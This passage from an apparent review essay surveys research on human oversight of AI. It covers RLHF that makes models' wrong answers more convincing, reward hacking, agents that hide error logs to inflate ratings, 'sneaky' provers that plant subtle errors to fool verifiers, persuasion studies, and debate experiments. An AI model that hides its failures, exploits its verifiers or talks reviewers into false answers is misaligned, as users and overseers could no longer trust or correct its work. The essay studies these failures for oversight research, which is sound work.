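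Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story. To do this, they replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and they also had it reason before answering. With the Chatbot Arena reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The corrected experiment therefore did not support the claim that RLHF makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

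Chandna and colleagues also ran the new model and prompts with the story cut short again and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance. They say that reward hacking disappeared here too, meaning that accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. That definition seems too narrow, because a model whose arguments score better while its answers stay at chance is still learning to convince without being right, which is close to what Wen and colleagues reported.

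The critique has other gaps. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, partly because each run took eight high-end processors about three days. They also didn't have people check the new answers, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong ones, 28% of the total, had become more convincing. They agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this is clearly true in theory and has happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users. But they object that the original experiment gives little idea of how strong the effect is when developers train on paid raters' judgments in the usual way.

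The programming result holds up better. The study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but in a forum version of their critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* (2025), they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The control run probably had the same limits, and if so, they can't explain why only the model trained on two simple tests misled reviewers so often. However, the reward based on those tests was a stand-in for human approval, and only ten people judged the programs.

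Wen and colleagues replied in the forum version that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts even if the leading ones can. They hid the story from the reward model to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long document. They still describe the deception as unintended, but accept that people can disagree about what counts as unintended. One reader objected that the paper had presented its set-up as standard practice rather than as a deliberately flawed model built to study a problem. The reader has a point. A table in the paper's appendix omits the story from the inputs of both the reward model and the answering model, although the answering model saw the beginning, so nobody could have learned from the table what each model saw.

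The reply is right, though, that reviewers in the experiment had too little time to read everything. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read, and they had three. Real raters often see more of the story than the original reward model, which saw none of it, but less than the corrected one, which saw all of it.

### When raters see only part of what happened

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) is a theoretical paper about what training does when raters lack some of the evidence. Its main example is an agent that installs software while a rater sees only the log. The agent can try the installation openly, try it with error messages switched off, or skip it.

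Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and the outcomes have the following made-up values. A hidden failure is worse than a visible one because nobody knows to repair it.

| What happened | True value | What the log shows | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | 10 | Success | 10 |
| Failed, error shown | −4 | Error | −4 |
| Failed, error hidden | −10 | Nothing | −1 |
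| Skipped | 0 | Nothing | −1 |

When the log is empty, the rater can't tell a hidden failure from a skipped installation. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent hid a failure, so she values an empty log at 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 0 = −1.

An agent that tries openly gets an average rating of 3 (half of 10 plus half of −4), which is also its true value. An agent that hides its errors gets an average rating of 4.5 (half of 10 plus half of −1), but its true value is 0. Training on her ratings therefore teaches the agent to hide errors, and collecting more ratings would not help.

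She could prevent this by being more suspicious. If she thought that an empty log hid a failure more than 40% of the time, she would value it below −4, and the agent would score higher by showing the error. After training, every empty log hides a failure, so her 10% estimate is far too low. Lang and colleagues note that a perfectly rational rater who knew exactly how the agent behaves would give correct ratings on average. Raters rarely know this, especially while training is changing the agent's behaviour.

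Raters can also be too suspicious. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a successful installation leaves an empty log unless the agent asks for a detailed one. A rater who assumes that an empty log means the agent skipped the work will reward the agent for printing a detailed log that she would prefer not to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hidden errors deceptive inflation.

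They prove that at least one of these must occur whenever the behaviour that looks best to the rater differs from the behaviour that is best. Let E⁺ be how much she overrates the agent on average and E⁻ how much she underrates it. Then

average rating − average true value = E⁺ − E⁻.

Switching from the best behaviour to the best-looking behaviour raises the average rating and lowers the average true value. This increases the left side, so E⁺ must rise or E⁻ must fall. In the hidden-error example, E⁺ rises from 0 to 4.5.

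Lang and colleagues tested whether developers could correct for what the rater can't see, using four tiny simulations with artificial raters. Ordinary RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them. A version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. This version needed to know exactly what the rater would believe on seeing each log, which no developer knows about real people. Even with that knowledge, the correction can fail. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so developers can't learn from any number of ratings what the rater thinks of switching them off.

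The theorem assumes that what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and that she compares the options sensibly apart from some random noise. It doesn't predict how large the effect is in practice, but it fits the reading experiment well. A reward model that isn't given the story is an extreme case of a rater who can't see what matters, and the trained model's invented statistics had the same effect as the empty log.

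### Training for answers that are easy to check

If raters miss errors because answers are hard to check, developers could reward answers for being easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems whose answers they knew. Their method repeats three steps:

1. Train a small model, the verifier, to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
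2. Train a much larger model, the prover, in two roles. In its helpful role, it earns rewards for right solutions that convince the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earns them for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training data and start again with a fresh verifier.

In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier ten times smaller made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool.

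Kirchner and colleagues tested whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check. They collected 15,983 verdicts from 75 people, later excluding four who did no better than chance. Each person had 45 seconds per solution and no paper or calculator. For comparison, the researchers had trained another prover only to get the right answer. It became very accurate but solved each problem in several ways at once, and late in training its text was largely unintelligible. People judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately than solutions written before training. Rewarding correctness therefore doesn't guarantee that people can check the result, although it did little harm to reviewers in Wen and colleagues' control experiment.

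After training, people judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as they had before, and it solved many more problems. It still solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. They suggest that having one model solve the problem and another write up the solution for people to check might reduce the loss, but they did not test this.

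All the wrong solutions in this study were ordinary mistakes by provers that were trying to be right. People judged deliberately misleading solutions only in a ten-person pilot, and their accuracy fell from round to round as the sneaky prover's errors became subtler. One late solution is correct except that it divides 1,150 square feet of wall by 400 square feet per gallon of paint and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it concludes that the job takes four gallons when three would do. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed, because participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or tired. If the pilot's result is right, the training made a model's deliberate errors harder to catch, although it made its ordinary mistakes easier to catch. The helpful and sneaky provers are the same model with different instructions, so a developer who uses this method also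 trains the model to deceive skillfully.

In the version of the experiment closest to pure training for approval, the prover's only reward was the verifier's score, whether the solution was right or wrong. Each round, the prover's accuracy eventually fell below 20% as it learned to exploit the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues added the resulting errors to the verifier's training data, and the collapse generally took longer in later rounds. Some larger verifiers eventually withstood a whole training run. However, people in the same flawed pilot became no better at judging the solutions.

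### An experiment that would settle the question

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the title of Wen and colleagues' paper, which is that training a small model on a reward that misses relevant facts can make its wrong answers more convincing to people. It is unknown whether this still happens when raters have the facts but too little time to use them, probably the most common case in practice.

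An experiment could compare four versions of one model on the reading task, all with access to the full story:

- the model before RLHF
- the model after RLHF on verdicts from people with unlimited time
- the model after RLHF on verdicts from people with three minutes
- the model after training on the known right answers.

New reviewers with three minutes each would then judge answers from all four. Half the questions would be ones that all four got wrong, and half would be ones that all four got right. If false acceptances rose only for the model trained on hurried verdicts, the remedy would be paying for more careful rating. If they rose just as much for the model trained on careful verdicts, more careful rating would not be enough.

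This experiment is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptances from 40% to 50%, the researchers would need about 390 wrong answers from each version. With an equal number of right answers, reviewers would have to give 3,120 verdicts. At three minutes each, that would take 156 hours, close to the 150 hours Wen and colleagues used. Finding enough wrong answers might be harder, because a model that is right 72% of the time has to answer about 1,400 questions to get 390 wrong. It would have to answer more if the other versions must get the same questions wrong.

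The researchers should also report how many wrong answers reviewers approve in total. Suppose RLHF raises accuracy from 49% to 72%, as in the corrected run, and also raises false acceptances from 46.7% to 70.2%, as in the original. Out of 1,000 answers, reviewers would approve 197 wrong ones instead of 238. Users would be better off overall, although reviewers would catch a much smaller share of the remaining errors.

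## Experiments on how readily people accept wrong answers from AI

The harm from a wrong AI answer depends on whether people accept it. Researchers usually study this by telling a model which answer to defend, so they know when the model is wrong and can control how often that happens. Each participant deals with one model, and no second system points out its errors.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. People first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how sure they were of each answer. The questions were tricky, and students in a trial run got only 47% right. One question was which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size.

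People then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The assistant had instructions to defend a particular answer as persuasively as it could, with false claims if necessary. Depending on the group, it defended the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the person's answer.

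The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after every conversation, while the 128 students in the second never did. In both experiments, the last conversation was about a question the person was unsure of. The third experiment assigned feedback at random. Its last conversation was about the question the person had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often people ended the last conversation agreeing with the assistant.

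| Last question | Feedback | Assistant right four times before | Assistant wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Person unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Person sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Person sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce people's trust in the next one, as the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. With feedback, people became much more careful, but 61% of those who were unsure still followed an assistant that had just been wrong four times.

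Feedback can also make people easier to mislead. After feedback had confirmed four of the assistant's answers as right, the assistant talked 67% of people out of a right answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% without feedback. Jones and colleagues emphasise that trust starts high and falls, because they found little sign of it rising from one conversation to the next. But the difference between 67% and 38% matters more for a system that is nearly always right, because honest feedback teaches people to trust it, even on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

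### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In the last conversation of the first experiment, people who were unsure switched to the assistant's answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% of the time when it was wrong. The difference could be due to chance, so their agreement was no evidence of whether the answer was right.

People who were more confident in their own answers were better at telling the assistants' true answers from false ones. Across the first and last conversations of all four experiments, the assistants persuaded people 81% of the time with true answers and 71% of the time with false ones. Jones and colleagues estimate that this gap is about 1 percentage point for someone who is 50% sure of their own answer and about 17 points for someone who is 90% sure. However, confidence was a poor guide to who was right, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence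 were wrong.

Much of the persuasion came from the arguments. In the third experiment, 17% of people who saw only a one-line message stating the assistant's answer adopted it on the last question, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. On earlier questions, people accepted false one-line messages about as often as true ones, but in conversation they accepted true answers clearly more often than false ones. Discussion therefore gives people some chance to notice a weak argument, but it also makes them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

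Noticing errors did not always make people more cautious. In the second experiment, people resisted many of the false answers in the first four conversations but trusted the assistant in the fifth as much as anyone else did. In the first experiment, people rated the always-wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still followed it most of the time. They thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. A reviewer who notices a deceptive system's false answers may therefore take them for honest mistakes.

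The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The participants were adults recruited online, and all of them got feedback. Across all conversations, they ended up agreeing with GPT-5 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. In the last conversation, they accepted GPT-5's answer 78% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, compared with 65% and 33% for the human advisers. If right and wrong answers are equally common, knowing whether a person accepted an answer gives about 0.02 bits of information about whether it was right for GPT-5, and about 0.08 bits for the human advisers.

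GPT-5 also lacked an accidental safeguard present in GPT-4.5, the model in the first three experiments. GPT-4.5 sometimes stopped defending a falsehood and told the person the right answer. On the questions that the fourth experiment reused, it did this in 4.6% of the conversations in which it was defending a falsehood. GPT-5 never did this in 702 conversations.

These rates probably overstate how often people would accept a wrong answer in ordinary use. Participants weren't rewarded for being right, most were students, and conversations in the first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. The assistant was also trying to mislead them, unlike a system that makes an ordinary mistake.

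### Explanations that sound convincing

An explanation can also be too persuasive even when it supports the model's actual conclusion. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested this on 320 people recruited online. Each person saw a short table of facts about a student or an adult, and predicted whether the student had passed a course or whether the adult had earned more than a certain income. Everyone also saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about two-thirds of the time for students and about three-quarters for incomes. A quarter of the participants saw the prediction without an explanation. The others saw it with an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

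Accuracy did not change significantly as the explanations became more persuasive, although Marusich and colleagues had expected it to fall. But the study had 80 people in each condition, so it could have missed a difference of two or three percentage points.

People followed the model most often when they saw a neutral explanation, significantly more than when they saw only the prediction. Extremely persuasive explanations slowed their decisions and did not increase agreement further, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language off-putting. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra agreement came from cases where the model was wrong. People who saw only the prediction were better at sensing when not to follow it.

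Facts such as a student's study time and absences don't settle whether the student passed, so nobody could have verified the prediction from the table. Even a good explanation written from the same facts could add little. The explanations also always supported the model's prediction, and people learned the right answer after every case. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when a model writes a persuasive explanation for an answer despite having evidence that the answer is wrong.

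### Moving towards the model's answer

Reviewers usually know what the system concluded before they start checking. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects reviewers. They used questions that lay people would find hard, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

In their first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, then questioned an older OpenAI model about them and answered again. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. People spent about seven minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, below the 75% they would have reached by copying the model's original answers.

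On average, the odds people gave the model's answer rose by a factor of about 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Someone who began 50% confident in the answer would have ended at 82% if it was right and 69% if it was wrong. People could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they still became much more confident in the wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone got the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer and argued for it. In 40, people had either noticed the model's contradictions or pieced the answer together from several of its replies. People would have fewer chances to reach the right answer in these ways with a stronger system that was consistently wrong or deceived skilfully.

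People had much better conditions in the second study. Over several weeks, 106 hired freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's written answer and then had about 20 minutes to research it online. They knew that these answers were right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also got a list of research suggestions from GPT-4.

Each person did 16 hours of research, at 20 minutes a question. They then answered 74% of the questions correctly, or 73% with the suggestions, compared with 75% for GPT-4. After the research, they were also more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

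Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and each one a reviewer confirms can make the conclusion seem more credible. This explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it because no randomly chosen group did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer. Questions that a model gets wrong may also be ones where a web search misleads people.

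The researchers separately recruited ten other people, who worked without the AI. They averaged 73%, the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone among the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but seeing the answer may pull both good and poor reviewers towards the system's own accuracy, which would reduce the best reviewers' accuracy the most.

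Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues, in which people who chatted with a model had outscored both the model alone and unaided people. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

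### Changed opinions and wrong answers

The largest experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, and better instructions raised it by up to 27%. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made the models' claims less accurate. This supports the selection argument's premise that selecting for persuasion can favour false statements.

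*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, compared AI models with human persuaders on British policy questions. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the models moved people about 14 points relative to a chat about something unrelated, while elite competitive debaters moved them 8.3 points and ordinary people 4.7. After eight hours of practice with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them, the debaters moved people 9.7 points, which was not a significant improvement.

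Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The models also raised more for charity than professional canvassers did, getting people to give an average of 14.7 pence more of a £1 bonus.

These figures measure shifts in opinion, so they are not false acceptance rates. Someone who moves 14 points towards a policy after hearing good arguments for it may have learned something, and there is no answer key to show that the new opinion is wrong. A person can also move from 60 to 74 without changing sides. But a reviewer who approves a faulty program has made an error, however good the arguments for it were.

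Hackenburg and colleagues counted and checked the factual claims in each conversation. The models made about 37 in each, and the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also unable to screen the claims for accuracy, as the share that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their conversation partner had lied or made things up.

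In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion on questions that could be marked right or wrong. In their main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned more for right answers. The quiz included trivia, questions that invite a wrong first guess, and forecasts. Some people worked alone. The others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person, that argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

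| | Share of answers right |
|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% |
| A person argued for the right answer | 78.0% |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% |

Claude moved people about as far towards wrong answers as towards right ones. If it had argued equally often for each, people would have answered 68.8% of questions correctly, slightly fewer than they did alone. Any ability they had to tell right answers from wrong ones came mostly from what they already knew, and the conversation did not improve it. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions gave a similar result. People answered 75.3% correctly alone, 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

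Liu and colleagues found that people learned to be somewhat warier. Claude's success in getting them to accept wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers hardly changed. This differs somewhat from the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people did not become warier without feedback. The trivia questions in Liu's study may explain the difference, because people who are certain of an answer can tell that the model is wrong without feedback, and few people are that certain about physics puzzles.

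### What a persuasion score measures

The size of the effect depends heavily on which cases researchers count. In early conversations of the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, people's confidence moved 53 points towards the assistant's answer when the assistant disagreed with them, and 8 points away when it agreed. An average over both cases would be much closer to the roughly 10 points typical of other studies. A developer who wants to know how often a system could overturn a correct judgment needs only the cases where the assistant disagreed.

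Measures differ even more when no people are involved. Companies increasingly test models automatically, with another model playing the person or judging the text. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published tests of this kind on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model tries to persuade someone to eat less meat. In another, it plays a con artist who wants a donation, and in a third, it tries to convince someone of a false claim.

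The tests ranked the models very differently, and seven models came first in at least one test. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.25 for the eight tests that gave stable results. It averaged zero for the five models, including the most capable ones, that the researchers ran through the providers' services.

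This is partly because capable models often decline to manipulate, and the tests score a refusal as a failure to persuade. When asked to defend false facts, GPT-5.6 Sol instead corrected them in 64% of its texts. When it did defend them, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. A very persuasive model can therefore score low because it usually declines to mislead. This illustrates Mahran's point that a poor result shows inability only if the system tried.

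Leaving out direct refusals raised the average correlation only to 0.34, so refusals don't fully explain why it was low. Results from the tests of honest argument correlated moderately with each other, but results from the tests of manipulation didn't correlate with those or with each other. Because a model played the person in most of the tests, the comparison can't show which test best predicts how often real reviewers would approve a wrong answer.

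### What might protect a reviewer

Careful thinkers seem somewhat harder to mislead. In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues gave people a questionnaire that includes how much they enjoy demanding thought. Those who scored one standard deviation higher were about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded. This is a correlation, so it doesn't show that telling reviewers to think harder would make them harder to mislead, and the instructions already told everyone to think critically.

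Paying people to be accurate clearly isn't enough to stop them from accepting wrong answers, and the evidence on whether it helps a little is weak. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, the half of participants who knew they could earn a £6 bonus did no better than the rest. But the bonus depended on whether an AI that imitated their questioning became more accurate, so it rewarded being right only very indirectly. In the second study, the later freelancers earned $15 for each right answer. They too became more confident in wrong answers after their research, and the group without suggestions again got 74% right. The researchers had changed the instructions at the same time, so they can't isolate the effect of the bonus. All the quiz takers in the study by Liu and colleagues had a financial reason to be accurate, and Claude still misled many of them.

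None of these experiments varied only the time people had. After twenty minutes of research, the freelancers were no more accurate than GPT-4, and few of them took longer when allowed to. Slowing the system down might work better. When Hackenburg and colleagues made a model write messages as short and as slow as a debater's, its effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters. They changed length and speed together, so either could be responsible. They also measured opinions, and limiting what a system may write would shorten its honest arguments too.

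There is little evidence on whether expertise makes people less likely to accept wrong answers from AI. People who told Jones and colleagues that they knew more about a field gave more accurate answers at first but were just as easily persuaded to abandon them, though only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced". Legal, medical or language experience made no clear difference among the freelancers either. Neither study tested a surgeon on surgery or a physicist on physics, so they provide almost no evidence about professionals who review work in their own field.

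The main gap in the evidence is that nearly all the subjects were students or other lay people, they judged only a few sentences or paragraphs at a time, and none of them faced a system far beyond expert level. The models that argued about checkable answers ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and a specialist could have corrected most of their errors.

These results could overstate or understate how readily experts accept wrong answers. A programmer reviewing a 2,000-line change can run the code, while participants in the physics puzzle experiments had no such feedback. But a fault is much harder to find in 2,000 lines than in a two-choice question. If the system is right in nearly everything she can check, she is in the same position as the participants who had seen four right answers confirmed.

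## Experiments with debate and other help for human judges

In the persuasion experiments, each person heard from only one model. Debate researchers use a similar setup, called consultancy, for comparison. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers, with an even chance that it is the wrong one. The judge can question the consultant and then picks an answer. In a debate, a second expert argues for the other answer, so comparing the two setups shows how much an opponent helps.

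Consultants are told to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always or never believes them will be right half the time. Most AI systems are right more often than that and have no instructions to defend errors. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which introduced consultancy, therefore describes it as a worst-case version of RLHF.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

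Parrish and colleagues reported in 2022 that, in the first trials with people, short debates did not help them answer hard questions about a text, whether the debaters had one turn or two.

Michael and colleagues got a better result a year later with longer debates, with people as both experts and judges. Most of the 19 participants were students on New York University's debate team. The questions concerned science-fiction stories of about 27,700 characters, which the debaters could read and the judge could not. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, up to 250 of them quoted from the story. The software highlighted these quotations, so the judge knew they were genuine. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to stop or to continue for a small penalty.

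Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. When both answers are equally likely beforehand, a verdict with 84% accuracy carries about 0.37 bits of information about the answer, and one with 74% accuracy carries about 0.17 bits. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time.

The judges' probabilities were less impressive than their verdicts. A judge's score was log₂ of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so judges in consultancies would have scored better on average by answering 50% immediately. Confident mistakes lower the score sharply, since a judge who is 95% sure of the wrong answer loses more than 4 points.

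These results depend a great deal on the hidden story. Because the stories were fictional, judges knew almost nothing at the start, and in 91% of debates their first estimate was between 45% and 55%. Every genuine quotation therefore gave them new evidence. If one debater quoted a sentence out of context, the other could quote the sentence after it. The average debate revealed only 3.5% of the story. Consultants revealed 5.8%, but their judges did worse, so the amount of evidence can't explain the advantage of debate. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim also becomes more believable when an informed opponent fails to refute it.

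The judges' mistakes, about 25 in each condition, fit this explanation. In 52% of the mistakes in consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the mistakes in debates, the honest debater had left out important evidence. In a third, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after a change of mind, so nobody could reply.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate made no detectable difference. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. In 2023, GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it did so and 74% when it argued for the right answer. Michael and colleagues infer that as experts become more skilled, judges do better in debates and worse in consultancies. That would suit scalable oversight, which needs methods that improve along with the systems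 they supervise. But the inference rests on comparing one model with one group of students, and neither of GPT-4's results differed significantly from the human ones. The researchers also added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through the study, after the group of debaters had changed.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used language models as the experts, again with stories the judges couldn't read. Debate helped the judges, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. The selection argument predicts the opposite for a single system, but here both sides became more persuasive, and the side with the right answer seems to have gained more. As in the earlier study, Khan and colleagues attribute most wrong verdicts in debates to the honest side, mainly because it chose poor quotations.

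Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, say that debate can beat consultancy in such experiments by bringing out evidence from the passage. The experiments are therefore a good model for the programmer who has no time to open most of the files, if two systems quote the relevant lines to her and the software confirms that the lines are there. They are a poorer model for a reviewer who can see all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning. Michael and colleagues say it isn't clear whether their result extends to gaps in reasoning or persuasion.

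### Debates without a hidden text

Reviewers also have opinions before they start, unlike people judging claims about a science-fiction story they haven't read. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people had strong views. The AI debaters could refer to evidence, but the judges couldn't see the sources. Debate helped the judges more than consultancy did, which suggests that its advantage isn't limited to subjects on which judges have no views.

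Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose subjects that few lay people follow, such as exascale supercomputers and mirror-image molecules. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that the ban held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then lost interest because such flights weren't viable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one statement in three turns of at most 100 words.

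The study had 507 participants in five experiments. They chose a statement, read one debate or questioned one consultant, and chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up. In one version, the second choice was about a different fact on the same topic, to test whether people had learned something more general.

| | People | Right before | Right after | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
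| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 → 73 |
| Debate, same question | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 → 57 |

Of the 92 people who answered the same question again after a debate, 19 switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. After a consultancy, 16 of 80 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. Consultancy raised people's confidence the most but did not improve their accuracy.

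The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, but the judges started below the 50% they would have got by guessing, and 57.6% is still a weak check on a two-way choice. Their final verdicts carried about 0.02 bits of information about which statement was true, roughly a twentieth of what the verdicts in Michael's debates carried. With 92 people, the 95% confidence interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%, so it includes 50%. The difference between 57.6% and the 48.8% after consultancy could also be due to chance, as could the improvement on related questions.

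People's starting beliefs made a large difference. Before the debate, they also said what they believed about the topic in general, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist. Among those with the right general belief, the share who answered the specific question correctly rose from 62% to 70%. Among those with the wrong one, it rose from 20% to 44%, so most were still wrong after the debate.

These judges may have done so much worse than Michael's partly because neither side could prove anything to them. One debater wrote that Concorde, a supersonic airliner, entered commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. A web search would have settled this in seconds, but the judges had only the two systems' conflicting claims. The two studies differ in other ways too. Carro's judges were online participants who read one fixed debate,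 while Michael's were mostly trained debaters who could ask questions and got feedback after every case.

People were right more often when they were confident. In a larger pool of judgments made after debates, 61.3% were right, compared with three-quarters of the 27.6% in which people rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. A developer could therefore train only on confident verdicts, but would have to discard most of the data, and a quarter of the remaining labels would still be wrong.

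Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models, most of them less capable than the debaters. The table shows the results for six models that had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
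| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the decline for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Most of the models already knew the facts, so they had little to gain from a debate and could be talked out of right answers. In another version, the researchers instructed each model to start from a true or a false general belief, which lowered accuracy before the debate to about 50%. Debate then raised it to about 60% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro but barely changed it for the other three large models. These judges may just have been following the instruction to hold a belief, so their results are hard to compare with people's.

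Debate improved people's scores more than models', but people still ended at 57.6%, below every model in the table except Gemma. The paper's title could wrongly suggest that people make better judges than models. The study measures how much debate adds to a judge's knowledge, and a developer choosing a judge would also want to know each judge's final score.

### Manipulative rhetoric

Debate should protect a judge from misleading arguments because the other side can expose them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one side uses rhetoric designed to exploit judges' weaknesses. They had language models debate who was guilty in four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. The judge had not read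 the story and saw three speeches from each side.

For each story, Liu and colleagues made one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, 68 in all. In the manipulated debates, one side used one of four techniques:

- making an early claim that colours how the judge reads everything after it (anchoring)
- writing at greater length
- using logical fallacies
- using technical or legal-sounding jargon.

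The side accusing the culprit used the technique in half of these debates, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half. This made it possible to separate the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

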